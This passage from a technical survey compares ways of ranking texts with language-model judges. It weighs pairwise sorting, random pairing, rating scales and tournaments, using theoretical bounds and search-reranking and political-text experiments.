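Wisznia and colleagues list cycles as a limitation of their results, and Qin and colleagues use heapsort but acknowledge that the answers are not guaranteed to be free of cycles. How much harm this does depends on how common cycles are, which a later section covers. *BlitzRank* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Dey that most rules for choosing winners from answers that may contain cycles need on the order of n² queries, the same order as comparing all pairs. Fewer queries are needed when the cycle at the top of the ranking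 is small, but the method that uses fewer finds only the top group. *BlitzRank* treats items in a cycle as tied, on the view that the judge has no consistent preference among them.

### Essays next to each other in the order

Sorting and random pairing use about the same number of queries on 100 essays, but with a perfect judge sorting finds the exact order and random pairing does not, because it misses some pairs that are adjacent in the true order. Suppose the judge never compares the 40th-best essay with the 41st. Every other essay is either better than both or worse than both, so swapping the two would change none of the judge's answers. Only a direct comparison can show which is better. *The Movement Complexity of Sorting* (2026) uses this argument in a proof about a measure other than the number of comparisons. It argues that an algorithm that skipped such a pair would give the same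 output for two different orders, and one of them would be wrong.

A full ranking of 100 essays therefore needs 99 particular comparisons, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Sorting finds them by narrowing down each essay's place. A schedule fixed in advance is guaranteed to include them only if it includes every pair. *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators* (Gelles, Lotker and Mallmann-Trenn, 2024) states that sorting takes on the order of n² comparisons instead of n log n when pairs can't be chosen in response to earlier answers.

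In one random round on 100 essays, a given pair meets with probability 1/99. Over ten rounds the chance is 1 − (98/99)¹⁰, or about 10%, so roughly 10 of the 99 necessary comparisons take place and the software has to guess the rest. Of the 50 pairs in places 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on down to 99 and 100, about 45 never meet, and swapping the two essays in any of those pairs would not contradict any answer. At least 2⁴⁵ orders, some 35 trillion, therefore fit the answers equally well. Adding rounds helps slowly, since a given pair has an even chance of meeting only after 69 rounds, which take 3,450 calls.

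Choosing pairs at random remains inefficient even when a lot is known about the essays beforehand. Jamieson and Nowak assume that the items are points at known positions in a d-dimensional space, that the true order ranks them by distance from one unknown point, and that every answer agrees with that order. They show that m random pairs out of N = n(n − 1)/2 identify the order with a probability of at most (m choose d)/(N choose d). If essays were better the closer they came to some unknown ideal length, and the software knew every length, only 4,951 orders of 100 essays would be possible, and 13 well-chosen questions would find the right one. With 500 random questions, the chance of finding it would be at most about 10%.

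Choosing pairs in two batches recovers much of the saving in comparisons. Gelles and colleagues describe a design that picks about √n essays at random as pivots and compares every essay with all of them in the first batch. The results sort the remaining essays into groups between the pivots, and the second batch compares all pairs within each group. With 100 essays and ten pivots, the first batch takes 945 comparisons and the second about 670 on average, for a total of around 1,600, compared with 4,950 for a single batch. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023) cites results by Bollobás and by Alon and Azar showing that, for any number of batches k, the number of comparisons grows like n^(1 + 1/k), apart from logarithmic factors. That is n² for one batch, n^1.5 for two and about n^1.33 for three.

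Mistakes between neighbours are small, and a school may not care about them. If a ranking had all 50 of those pairs reversed and everything else right, its Kendall coefficient would still be 0.98. Ten random rounds give a lower coefficient than this, because their scores are also coarse.

### How coarse the scores are

After R rounds, an essay has between 0 and R wins, so there are at most R + 1 different win counts. For 100 essays, ten rounds allow only 11 win counts. With a perfect judge, the essays spread almost evenly over those counts, about nine to each, and roughly one pair in twelve ties. Giving all 100 essays different win counts takes at least 99 rounds, or 4,950 calls, which is as many as comparing every pair.

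Luck in which opponents an essay draws causes more error than ties do. An essay in the middle of the list beats a random opponent half the time, so after ten rounds it has 5 wins on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. One win corresponds to about ten places on a list of 100, so a middling essay can easily land 16 places too high or too low even if the judge makes no mistakes. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 40 rounds. Elo and Bradley-Terry can correct for part of the luck once there are enough results.

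### Linking the whole list together

Too few rounds can also leave parts of the list unconnected. After one round, the 100 essays form 50 separate pairs. After two rounds, they form closed loops in which each essay has met its two neighbours, or single pairs that have met twice. If there is more than one such group, no chain of answers connects essays in different groups, so ranking them against each other requires an assumption, such as that the groups are equally good on average.

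The chance that two rounds produce one loop containing every essay is

(n − 2)(n − 4) … 2 / ((n − 1)(n − 3) … 1)

After two rounds of random pairings, the chance that all the essays are linked in one group is 41% for ten essays and 13% for 100. These chances follow from counts of loops and pairings in *Even flying cops should think ahead* (2018), a paper about a pursuit game played on networks. On average, two rounds leave 100 essays in about three separate groups.

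A third round almost always joins the separate groups. When it fails, it is most often because two essays were paired with each other in all three rounds. In a list of 100 essays, this happens to some pair about 0.5% of the time. Larger isolated groups are even rarer, so three rounds connect the whole list about 99.5% of the time.

Random pairing does well here because every essay is compared in every round. Three rounds take 150 comparisons. If the software drew 150 of the 4,950 possible pairs independently, about five essays would have no comparison at all. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) draws pairs independently and notes that the number of comparisons must then grow like n log n just to link all n items through chains of comparisons. For 100 essays, this becomes likely at somewhat more than 230 comparisons.

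Requiring a connected list ensures only that some chain of answers links any two essays, and that chain may not show which is better. For example, if A and B both beat C, they are connected, but their order is still unknown.

### What sorting costs when the judge makes mistakes

Real judges make mistakes, so several of the comparisons that fix the order will be wrong if the software asks about each pair once. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, Gu and Xu (2023) worked out the cost of correcting for this. They assume that each answer is wrong with the same probability p, independently of all the others, and that the software may repeat a question. To get the whole order right with a probability that approaches 1 as the list grows, it needs about

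[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))] · n log₂ n

comparisons, where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the number of bits of information in one answer. No algorithm can do better. The first term covers the cost of locating each essay in the list. The second covers the cost of comparing neighbours often enough to be sure about all of them. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the terms are 1.88 and 0.39, and the total comes to about 1,500 comparisons for 100 essays. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists, so for 100 essays it is a rough guide.

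A language model's repeated answers violate the assumption of independence. If it picks the wrong essay because that essay is longer, it will probably do so again when the software repeats the question. Gu and Xu discuss the extreme case, in which the software can query each pair only once. With a constant error rate, no method can then be nearly certain of putting a long list in exactly the right order, but a close order is still possible. They cite an algorithm by Geissmann and colleagues for error rates below 1/16. With high probability, it puts every item within a constant times log n positions of its true place, and the displacements add up to at most a constant times n.

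A bound from November 2026 drops the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, rank language models by people's preferences between their answers. A sorting algorithm asks for one pair of models at a time. For each pair, the software collects judgements on different prompts until the evidence for one model passes a threshold, which keeps the chance of naming the wrong winner below a chosen level α. It then passes the winner to the sorting algorithm. The expected total number of judgements is at most

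M × E[max (log(1/α) / G + C)]

Here M is an upper limit on the number of comparisons the sorting algorithm requests. For merge sort, M grows like n log n. G is the speed at which evidence accumulates for a pair, C is a constant for that pair, and the maximum is over all pairs the algorithm might request.

The number of judgements needed per pair rises steeply as the two items become more alike. If the software takes prompts as they come, G is p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)), where p is the share of judgements that favour the better item. If the software ranks 100 items and divides a 5% risk of error equally among all 4,950 possible pairs, then, leaving out the constant C, a pair needs about 31 judgements when p is 90%, 570 when p is 60% and 57,500 when p is 51%. The bound is calculated as if every comparison needed as many judgements as the hardest pair, so one near-tie anywhere in the list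 makes it very large. The actual number of judgements depends on which pairs the sorting algorithm requests and can be much lower. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a tighter bound based on those pairs.

The result has two limits when applied to essays. The theorem assumes fresh judgements, which is reasonable when each one uses a new prompt, but a school has only one text per pupil and would have to ask the same question again. The theorem also guarantees only agreement with the ranking that the same sorting algorithm would produce if given the true winner of every pair. If those winners form a cycle, that ranking depends on the algorithm and the order of its input.

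### What random pairs cost when the judge makes mistakes

*Rank Centrality* gives the best-known guarantee for random pairs. In its method, an imaginary walker moves between items that have been compared. The more often item B beat item A, the more likely the walker is to step from A to B. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Beating a strong item raises a score more than beating a weak one, because the walker visits strong items more often.

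Negahban and colleagues prove that the scores come close to the true strengths if the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the software draws pairs independently and the total number of comparisons grows slightly faster than n log n. With d opponents per item on average and k comparisons per pair, the relative error is at most

8C · b^(5/2) · √(log n / (kd))

where b is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest and C is a constant that sets how likely the bound is to hold. The result concerns the rate of growth and has no practical force on a list of 100. The probability in the theorem is above zero for 100 items only if C is more than 4, and the theorem then requires more than 700 opponents per item, when there are only 99. The factor b also penalizes a good judge. If the best essay beats the worst 99 times in 100, b is 99, and b^(5/2) is nearly 100,000.

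Estimated scores can also be close to the true strengths without giving the correct order. Negahban and colleagues weight each misplaced pair by the squared difference in strength, so swapping two nearly equal items adds almost nothing to the error. Their guarantee is therefore compatible with the neighbour argument, which rules out recovering the exact order with this many queries.

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, ask when plain win counts give exactly the right order. They do not assume Bradley-Terry or any other formula for the chance that one item beats another. They define an item's true score as its chance of beating an item drawn at random from the list, and the true order as the order of those scores. If m is the average number of comparisons per item, win counts recover the whole order with near certainty when every two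 neighbouring scores differ by at least

8 √(log n / m)

They also prove that no other method can manage with a gap much smaller than this, apart from the constant.

The condition is hard to meet because all the scores have to fit between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on every pair, however far apart the essays are. On a list of 100, neighbouring scores then differ by 0.008, and the theorem requires about 230 million comparisons. The theorem's constant is larger than necessary, and a calculation with the normal distribution suggests that comparing every pair about 300 times, or 1.5 million comparisons in all, would give a 95% chance of a fully correct order. That is still about a thousand times as many comparisons as sorting needs under Gu and Xu's formula with the same error rate. Win counts need so many because only direct comparisons between two neighbours help to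 separate them, while mistakes against the 98 other essays add noise to both counts. A judge whose mistakes fall mainly on close pairs would need fewer comparisons, since comparisons with distant essays would add almost no noise.

Shah and Wainwright's result also depends on drawing new pairs as the number of comparisons grows. In simulations for *Rank Centrality*, Negahban and colleagues fixed the pairs at the start and increased the number of times they repeated each comparison. The win ratio's error stayed constant, because some items had drawn harder opponents and repeating the same comparisons could not correct for that. The errors of their own method and of a full Bradley-Terry fit kept shrinking. With a limited budget, a school that ranks by win counts should therefore spend extra calls on new opponents before it repeats old pairs.

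## Experiments on ranking search results

Many of the experiments that compare ranking procedures on the same items come from search, and their design hardly varies. A keyword search, usually BM25, fetches 100 passages for a query. The judge reorders them, and researchers compute NDCG@10 from relevance grades that people gave the passages. Almost every study uses two test sets, with 43 and 54 queries over 8.8 million web passages, from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. A larger collection, BEIR, covers subjects such as medicine, news and scientific fact-checking. All scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

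### The 2023 experiment

Later studies of pairwise comparison mostly measure their results against a 2023 experiment by Qin and colleagues, which used three open models that are all now obsolete. The table gives NDCG@10 for the largest, FLAN-UL2.

| Procedure | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Average of seven BEIR sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 50.6 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| Yes/no rating | 64.6 | 65.4 | 45.2 |
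| All pairs | 72.4 | 70.7 | 52.8 |
| Heapsort | 71.9 | 69.4 | 49.8 |
| Ten sliding passes | 72.7 | 70.5 | 53.6 |

All three pairwise procedures beat yes/no rating by 4 to 8 points in every column. The other pointwise method asks the judge to write a question about the passage and measures the probability that it would produce the actual query. It did worse on the TREC sets, at 59.0 and 60.0. Model size mattered less than the procedure. With all pairs, FLAN-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 69.8 and 68.1, higher than FLAN-UL2 scored with either kind of rating, although FLAN-UL2 is nearly seven times as large.

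Heapsort scored 0.5 to 3 points lower than all pairs in all nine cases (three models on the two TREC sets and the BEIR average). This is probably because a sort relies on each answer it gets, while a win count combines 99 comparisons, so one wrong answer matters less. The loss is small given that heapsort skips most of the pairs.

Qin and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, but the method also works when the judge writes its choice. FLAN-UL2 scored 72.4 on the 2019 set either way, and about 0.02% of the written answers were in the wrong format. Comparing all pairs with text-bison, a commercial Google model of the time, scored 73.8 and 71.7.

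The FLAN models' TREC scores may be slightly inflated, because their training included a question-answering task built from MS MARCO, the collection that supplied the TREC passages. Qin and colleagues note, though, that this task involved no ranking. The BEIR sets do not have this problem, and comparing all pairs beat yes/no rating by just as much there.

### Sliding passes and the starting order

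Each sliding pass is a bubble-sort pass from the bottom of the list to the top. The winner of each comparison is then compared with the next passage up, so the best passage can move from last place to first in one pass.

The other passages move much less. A passage drops one place when it loses to one moving up the list, and this can happen only once per pass, so after ten passes the lower 90 are still largely in the search engine's order.

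The scores on the 2019 set rise with more passes, from 57.6 after one to 61.5 after two, 64.6 after three and 72.7 after ten. NDCG for first place alone rose from 54.3 with the keyword search to 78.3 after one pass, and was the same after ten. A single pass from top to bottom scored 54.1, compared with 57.6 from bottom to top, because it carries a poor passage down the list and lifts each of the others by only one place.

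Qin and colleagues then reversed the starting order, so that the passages the keyword search ranked highest came last. The score stayed at 72.4 with all pairs, but fell from 72.7 to 64.8 with ten sliding passes and from 57.6 to 26.0 with one.

If the judge's answers had all fitted a single order, ten passes would have found the same top ten from any starting order. The fall after ten passes must therefore come from conflicting answers, either across different pairs or when the judge sees the same two passages swapped. If the two prompts for a pair give conflicting answers, the pair counts as a tie and keeps its current order. A good passage that starts in 95th place has to win about 90 comparisons in a row to reach the top, and one tie stops it until the next pass.

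A good starting order can also hide the judge's mistakes. Ten sliding passes have the highest BEIR average in the table, but their lead over all pairs comes entirely from Touché, where the task is to find arguments on a question. On the other six sets, all pairs averages 56.6 and sliding passes 56.2. On Touché, keyword search scores 44.2, ten sliding passes 37.9 and all pairs 29.7. Every model in the experiment made the keyword order worse there, and sliding passes did less damage because they changed less of it.

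The same weakness affects windows in which the judge orders many passages at once. Each window has to carry forward enough passages to fill the top of the list. *BlitzRank* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 74.0 on the 2019 set with windows of 20, which carry ten passages to the next window, and 56.4 with windows of ten, which carry five.

Essays have no such helpful starting order, so sliding passes would lose their main advantage.

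### How much of the lead came from the yes/no scale

Qin and colleagues allowed the rating judge only two answers. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, suspected that this made rating look worse than it is. They had GPT-4o rate passages on scales of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 levels, with each level described in the prompt. They used only the number the model wrote, not its probabilities. For comparison, they had the same model order the passages directly, in overlapping windows. The averages over ten public test sets follow.

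| Method with GPT-4o | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Rating, 2 levels | 52.7 |
| Rating, 3 levels | 55.8 |
| Rating, 5 levels | 56.8 |
| Rating, 7 levels | 57.4 |
| Rating, 11 levels | 57.1 |
| Ordering in windows | 58.5 |

The gap between rating and ordering shrank from 5.8 points to between 1 and 1.5, mostly because of the third level. The ordering method used about 3.4 times as many tokens.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the 11-level test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Ordering was significantly better in nine of the 40 combinations of model and test set, all on the same three sets. The other 31 results do not show that the methods are equal, because several sets have only about 50 queries, and a real difference of a point or two can easily fail to reach significance with so few.

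Public test sets may also hide differences between methods, because they have been on the internet for years and a model that had memorised the right answers would do equally well with any method. Godfrey and colleagues therefore built two private sets from documents on US federal tax law, with 334 queries and relevance labels that experts finished in May 2024, after the models' training data ended. On these sets, ordering beat rating significantly in every case but one, though by a slim margin for GPT-4o and Claude.

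*Likert or Not* did not test pairwise comparison, but it does show that the yes/no baseline was too weak to settle whether pairwise comparison is better than rating. Moving from two rating levels to 11 raised GPT-4o's score by 9.2 points on the 2019 set and 6.1 on the 2020 set. With FLAN-UL2, comparing all pairs had beaten yes/no rating by 7.8 and 5.3 points on those sets. A finer scale could therefore account for the whole lead if FLAN-UL2 gained as much from it as GPT-4o did, but neither study tested this.

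In *RankSteer*, Wang, Chen and Verberne (2026) ran the missing comparison on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model rated passages yes or no, rated them from 0 to 4, and compared pairs of passages in a heapsort that stopped at the top ten. The table gives averages over eight BEIR sets, on which the keyword search scores 43.6.

| Judge | Yes/no | 0 to 4 | Pairwise heapsort |
|---|---|---|---|
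| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3 | 44.4 | 49.3 |

Reranking with yes/no ratings gave worse results than not reranking. Using a five-level scale instead closed 60% to 75% of the gap between yes/no ratings and pairwise comparison, leaving pairwise comparison 2 to 5 points ahead. For small models, most of the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison therefore came from the yes/no scale, though part of it was real.

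The pattern did not hold on every dataset. On TREC 2020, Llama scored 61.1 with yes/no, 51.9 with the finer scale and 61.0 with pairs. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. When the yes/no prompt opened with a neutral line telling Llama that it was a search assistant, its BEIR average rose from 41.3 to 45.4, a larger gain than it got from the finer scale.

Wang, Chen and Verberne suspect that the model's internal state holds more information about relevance than its yes/no answers show. To test this, they shifted that state in directions estimated from five queries of the 2019 set. On TREC 2020, the adjusted yes/no ratings equalled or beat pairwise comparison for all three models. On BEIR, the ratings still trailed by about 1 point for Llama and nearly 9 for Qwen. The method needs access to the model's internal state, which commercial services do not give.

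How much a finer scale helps also depends on the judge. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) compared yes/no answers with a four-level scale on 14 test sets. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. It did better with four levels on 13 of the 14 sets and gained 1.8 points on average. With the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini did better with four levels on nine sets and worse on four, and gained half a point on average. Jev read 20 passages per request and answered a separate question about each, so the test differs slightly from rating every passage in its own prompt.

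A 2026 experiment with a newer model suggests that pairwise comparison keeps its advantage in picking the best of a few good candidates. *Action-Aligned Retrieval with Pairwise Multimodal Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Search* describes a system that searches for images of people from a written description of what they are doing. An initial search picked ten candidates, and Qwen3.5-9B either scored each one or compared them in pairs. Scoring put the right image first for 80.1% of queries, using ten calls per query. Pairwise comparison did so for 84.9%, using about nine. The two methods put the right image in the first five equally often.

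### Group tournaments

Chen and colleagues tested rating, comparison and TourRank, a tournament method, all on GPT-3.5. Their results include NDCG@20, which scores only the first 20 places of a ranking.

| Procedure with GPT-3.5 | 2019, top 10 | 2020, top 10 | 2019, top 20 | 2020, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0 to 10 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Yes/no rating | 62.5 | 63.4 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
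| Ordering in windows | 68.2 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 59.1 |
| All pairs | 68.2 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| One tournament | 66.2 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 |
| Ten tournaments | 71.6 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 66.1 |

Rating from 0 to 10 did about 8 points worse than yes/no, the opposite of what Godfrey and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Several differences could explain this. The 0-to-10 method ranked passages by the number the judge wrote, which leaves many ties, while the yes/no method ranked them by probability. Godfrey and colleagues also point out that the 0-to-10 prompt, unlike theirs, did not describe what each number meant. GPT-3.5 was also a much weaker model than GPT-4o. A longer scale therefore does not guarantee a better ranking.

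TourRank borrows its format from the group stages of a football World Cup. The software divides the passages into groups, each with a mix of passages that the search engine ranked high and low, and shuffles the order within each group. The judge picks the best few passages in each group. These earn a point and advance to the next stage, where the software sorts them into new groups.

Suppose a tournament cuts 100 passages to 50, then to 20, then to 10. The final ten get 3 points each, the next ten get 2, another 30 get 1, and the remaining 50 get none, so one tournament leaves four groups of tied passages. TourRank runs several tournaments, reshuffling the passages each time, and adds up the points. This breaks many of the ties and averages out position bias. The tournaments can run at the same time, but the stages within each must run in order.

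Ten tournaments scored about 3 points higher than comparing all pairs on both sets. The judge also read fewer passages, about 200 per tournament and so 2,000 for all ten, compared with 9,900 for all pairs. Reversing or shuffling the starting order made almost no difference to the tournaments, but it badly hurt the method that orders passages in windows.

The gains were smaller when the search engine was better. SPLADE++, a neural search system, scores 73.1 on the 2019 set by itself, and running ten tournaments on the passages it found raised the score to 75.4. Part of the improvement in all these experiments is due to the poor initial keyword order.

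### Comparing ten passages at a time

By 2025 the leading models could order 10 or 20 passages in one reply reliably enough to replace many separate comparisons. *BlitzRank*, which Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, builds on a well-known puzzle about finding the three fastest of 25 horses in as few races as possible, with five horses to a race. The minimum is seven races, which requires using the full finishing order of each race and not only its winner.

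When the judge orders ten passages, it gives results for 45 pairs. The software stores these results and, as sorting algorithms do, infers some of the others without calling the judge. It forms the next group from passages near the top whose ranks are still undecided. It stops once it has results for each of the current top ten against all 99 other passages. This takes about 14 calls with groups of ten and about seven with groups of 20.

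Agrawal and colleagues compared *BlitzRank* with pairwise heapsort on 14 test sets, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over both models, heapsort scored 57.0 with 324,000 input tokens per query, and *BlitzRank* scored 56.9 with 42,000, about an eighth as many. They also tested *BlitzRank* on three other models but did not run pairwise heapsort on those.

The other methods in the test were almost as good. Ordering in windows, single tournaments and several more elaborate procedures all scored between 56.0 and 57.0 on average, against 41.1 for the keyword search. Some of the differences are probably noise. Running the window method again on its own output raised the score by 0.2 with GPT-4.1 and lowered it by 0.6 with Gemini 3 Flash. With models of this strength, the choice among these comparison methods hardly affects the quality of the top ten, so it can be based on cost. The test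 did not include pointwise rating, which would have been cheaper still.

Reranking again lowered the score on Touché, where pairwise comparison with GPT-4.1 got 35.4, against 44.2 for the keyword search. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes this to the dataset's many short texts and many passages that no person graded. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that a prompt asking for relevance does not fit a test of argument quality. Either way, a low score on such a dataset may come from the reference grades or the prompt rather than the ranking procedure.

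### The order below tenth place

In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, the all-pairs method compared every passage with every other, while ten sliding passes left most of the list close to the keyword order. Their NDCG@10 scores were still within 0.3 points of each other on both TREC sets, because NDCG@10 ignores places 11 to 100. A school that used NDCG@10 to choose between the two methods would see almost no difference, even though sliding passes would rank only ten of its pupils and all pairs would rank every one.

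In Chen and colleagues' results for 2019, all pairs and ordering in windows tie at 68.2 on the top ten, but all pairs leads by 2.4 points on the top 20. On the 2020 set, its lead grows from 2.8 points on the top ten to 4.9 on the top 20. The window method carries only ten passages to the top, so its order gets worse just below that point. The table does not show what happens around places 30 to 90, where a tournament leaves many passages with few points or none.

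Finding the full order also takes more calls than finding the top ten. Agrawal and colleagues simulated a judge that never contradicts itself and ran *BlitzRank* until every item's place was certain. For 100 items, this took about 38 calls with groups of ten, nearly three times as many as for the top ten, and about 14 calls with groups of 20, twice as many as for the top ten.

The reference rankings are too coarse for a better measure to solve the problem. The TREC graders used four levels, from a passage that has nothing to do with the query to one that answers it exactly. Passages with the same grade have no order, so a judge would get no credit for sorting them carefully, and most of a keyword search's lower results tend to share the bottom grade. With essays, the one in 60th place is usually better than the one in 80th, and teachers' marks can reflect the difference.

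Godfrey and colleagues ran one test that counts every passage. They had the judge order a window of passages and rate each one, then compared these ratings with those the same model gave to passages one at a time. They measured the probability that a relevant passage gets a higher rating than an irrelevant one, and also used a measure that gives more weight to mistakes near the top. Across the 40 combinations of model and test set, seeing other passages made the ratings significantly better in ten and significantly worse in 15 to 17, depending on the measure. So when passages below the top ten also counted, rating passages alone separated relevant from irrelevant ones at least as well as rating them side by side. However, the test had only these two classes and did not include pairwise comparison.

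## Experiments against human ratings of texts

Search tests show little about how well a method produces a full ranking. Researchers who study other qualities of texts, such as how coherent a summary is or how negative a political advertisement is, have finer-grained reference ratings and often evaluate the whole ranking. Their experiments gave conflicting results on whether a language model should rate texts or compare them. In the most detailed experiment, ratings matched or beat comparisons, but only when the software averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of using the rating the model wrote.

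### Ratings and comparisons of political texts

Licht and colleagues tested both procedures on three collections of texts about US politics. The smallest contains 334 survey answers about immigration, ordered by how much fear or worry they express. Another contains the scripts of 935 advertisements from the 2008 Senate campaigns, ordered by how negative they are about a candidate. The largest contains 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, ordered by how much the speaker is grandstanding, which means taking positions instead of asking for facts.

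Online workers compared 6,489 pairs of survey answers, 9,489 pairs of advertisements and 38,348 pairs of statements, so a typical text was compared with between 20 and 38 others. Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and treated the order of the estimated strengths as the true ranking. They measured each judge's Spearman correlation with that ranking on 100 texts per collection.

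The judges were five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each rated the texts from 1 to 9 and compared the pairs that the workers had judged. For every pair, the researchers ran four prompts, swapping the order of the texts and their labels, and averaged the probabilities. They then fitted a second Bradley-Terry model to the results to get a ranking.

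When the software used the number each judge wrote, the ratings bunched on a few values and pairwise comparison ranked the texts better. With probability-weighted ratings, rating ranked them better than pairwise comparison. The table gives the correlations for four of the judges, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Judge | Immigration, rating | Immigration, pairs | Advertisements, rating | Advertisements, pairs | Grandstanding, rating | Grandstanding, pairs |
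|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The fifth judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.90 with ratings and 0.84 with comparisons on the advertisements, and 0.65 and 0.54 respectively on grandstanding. On the survey answers, the lead for ratings in the table is at most 0.03, no more than the uncertainty from testing on 100 texts. On the other two collections, the lead ranges from 0.02 to 0.25 and is largest for Llama 3.1 8B.

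Ratings also required far fewer prompts. Rating every survey answer once takes 334 prompts, while comparing the 6,489 pairs of answers with four prompts each takes about 26,000.

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with the workers' choices on 77% of the survey pairs, 81% of the advertisement pairs and 67% of the grandstanding pairs, whether it compared the texts or rated them separately. The two procedures still produced different rankings. One likely reason is that a single worker's choice is noisy, so small differences between procedures do not show until the Bradley-Terry fit combines 20 or more choices per text.

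The judges compared only pairs that people had already compared, and a school with unmarked essays has no such list. Using these pairs probably didn't put the comparisons at a disadvantage, because the reference and the judge's ranking lacked evidence on the same pairs, which should make them more alike. Licht and colleagues also doubled the number of pairs for the survey answers, and the correlation hardly changed.

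Bunched ratings distort the distances between texts more than their order. On the advertisements, Llama 3.3 70B's weighted ratings clustered near 0, 0.9 and 1 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its typical error against the reference strengths was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Qwen2.5 72B, but its rank correlation was only slightly lower. Small differences in probability within each cluster still helped order the texts. The clusters therefore matter mainly to users who need to know how much more negative one advertisement is than another, not just how they rank.

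### The human reference

People show the opposite pattern from these models. David Carlson and Jacob Montgomery, who collected the survey and advertisement comparisons in 2017, found that online workers' comparisons measured both qualities more reliably than experts' direct ratings. People differ on what a 7 means, and one person's idea of it can drift over a long session. A language model that reads every text in a fresh prompt with the same instructions has neither problem, which may be why it gains less from comparisons.

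The experts' ratings correlated with the reference at 0.77 for the survey answers and 0.85 for the advertisements. Qwen2.5 72B's ratings had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.91. The reference came from online workers' comparisons, so these results show only that the model's ratings were closer to those comparisons than the experts' ratings were.

The reference also contains mistakes. Licht and colleagues picked the 60 pairs of survey answers on which Qwen2.5 72B's ratings and the reference disagreed most, and had four people judge them without knowing which method had produced which order. The majority agreed with the model on 41 pairs, with the reference on one, and with neither on the other 18. Two of the four judges were study authors, and the four often disagreed. Even so, the result suggests that part of the gap between 0.87 and a perfect score comes from errors in the reference.

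Researchers can use existing human comparisons to train a small model to rate texts. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large on 2,000 human-judged pairs from each collection. The trained model gives each text a single score, so ranking a new list takes one pass per text. Its correlations on the three collections were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted model. On grandstanding, 500 pairs were enough to match the prompted models.

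### How much ties cost

Wang and colleagues directly compared averaging over a judge's probabilities with taking its most likely judgment. They gave four judges pairs of chatbot answers in which people had already chosen the better one, and counted a tie as half right. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and type of question.

Nearly all of the gain from weighting the ratings comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, GPT-4o's plain ratings were right 84.0% of the time and its weighted ratings 88.0%. The plain ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The weighted ratings were right on 72% of those pairs, so breaking the ties accounts for 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 points of a 7.1-point gain.

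How the software uses the probabilities makes little difference, as long as it uses all of them. One alternative lowers a text's score if the judge gives some probability to much worse ratings, and it reached 88.4% with GPT-4o. Another calculates how often a rating drawn at random for one answer would beat a rating drawn for the other, and it reached 87.8%. The median, which is always a whole number, reached only 84.6%.

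Asking for an explanation first removed much of the benefit. Llama 3.1 8B's weighted ratings were right 79.3% of the time when it answered immediately and 72.7% when it explained itself first. Across all four judges, immediate scores were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per format, so a better prompt might reduce accuracy less.

Ties are just as common in current models. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three open models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and Nemotron 3 Nano) score 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and multiples of five made up between 75% and almost 100% of the scores. Between 10% and 14% of randomly chosen pairs tied, which is what a scale with seven to ten equally used levels would produce. By the same measure, a five-point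 scale was equivalent to about 3.3 to 4.2 levels. For all three models, the 0 to 100 scale therefore had only two to three times as many effective levels as the five-point scale, despite having twenty times as many values. A tie rate of 10% to 14% would leave 500 to 700 pairs undecided in a list of 100 essays.

The prompt can spread the scores out somewhat. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports that ratings from 0 to 10 pile up between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discourages the judge from using the middle of the scale.

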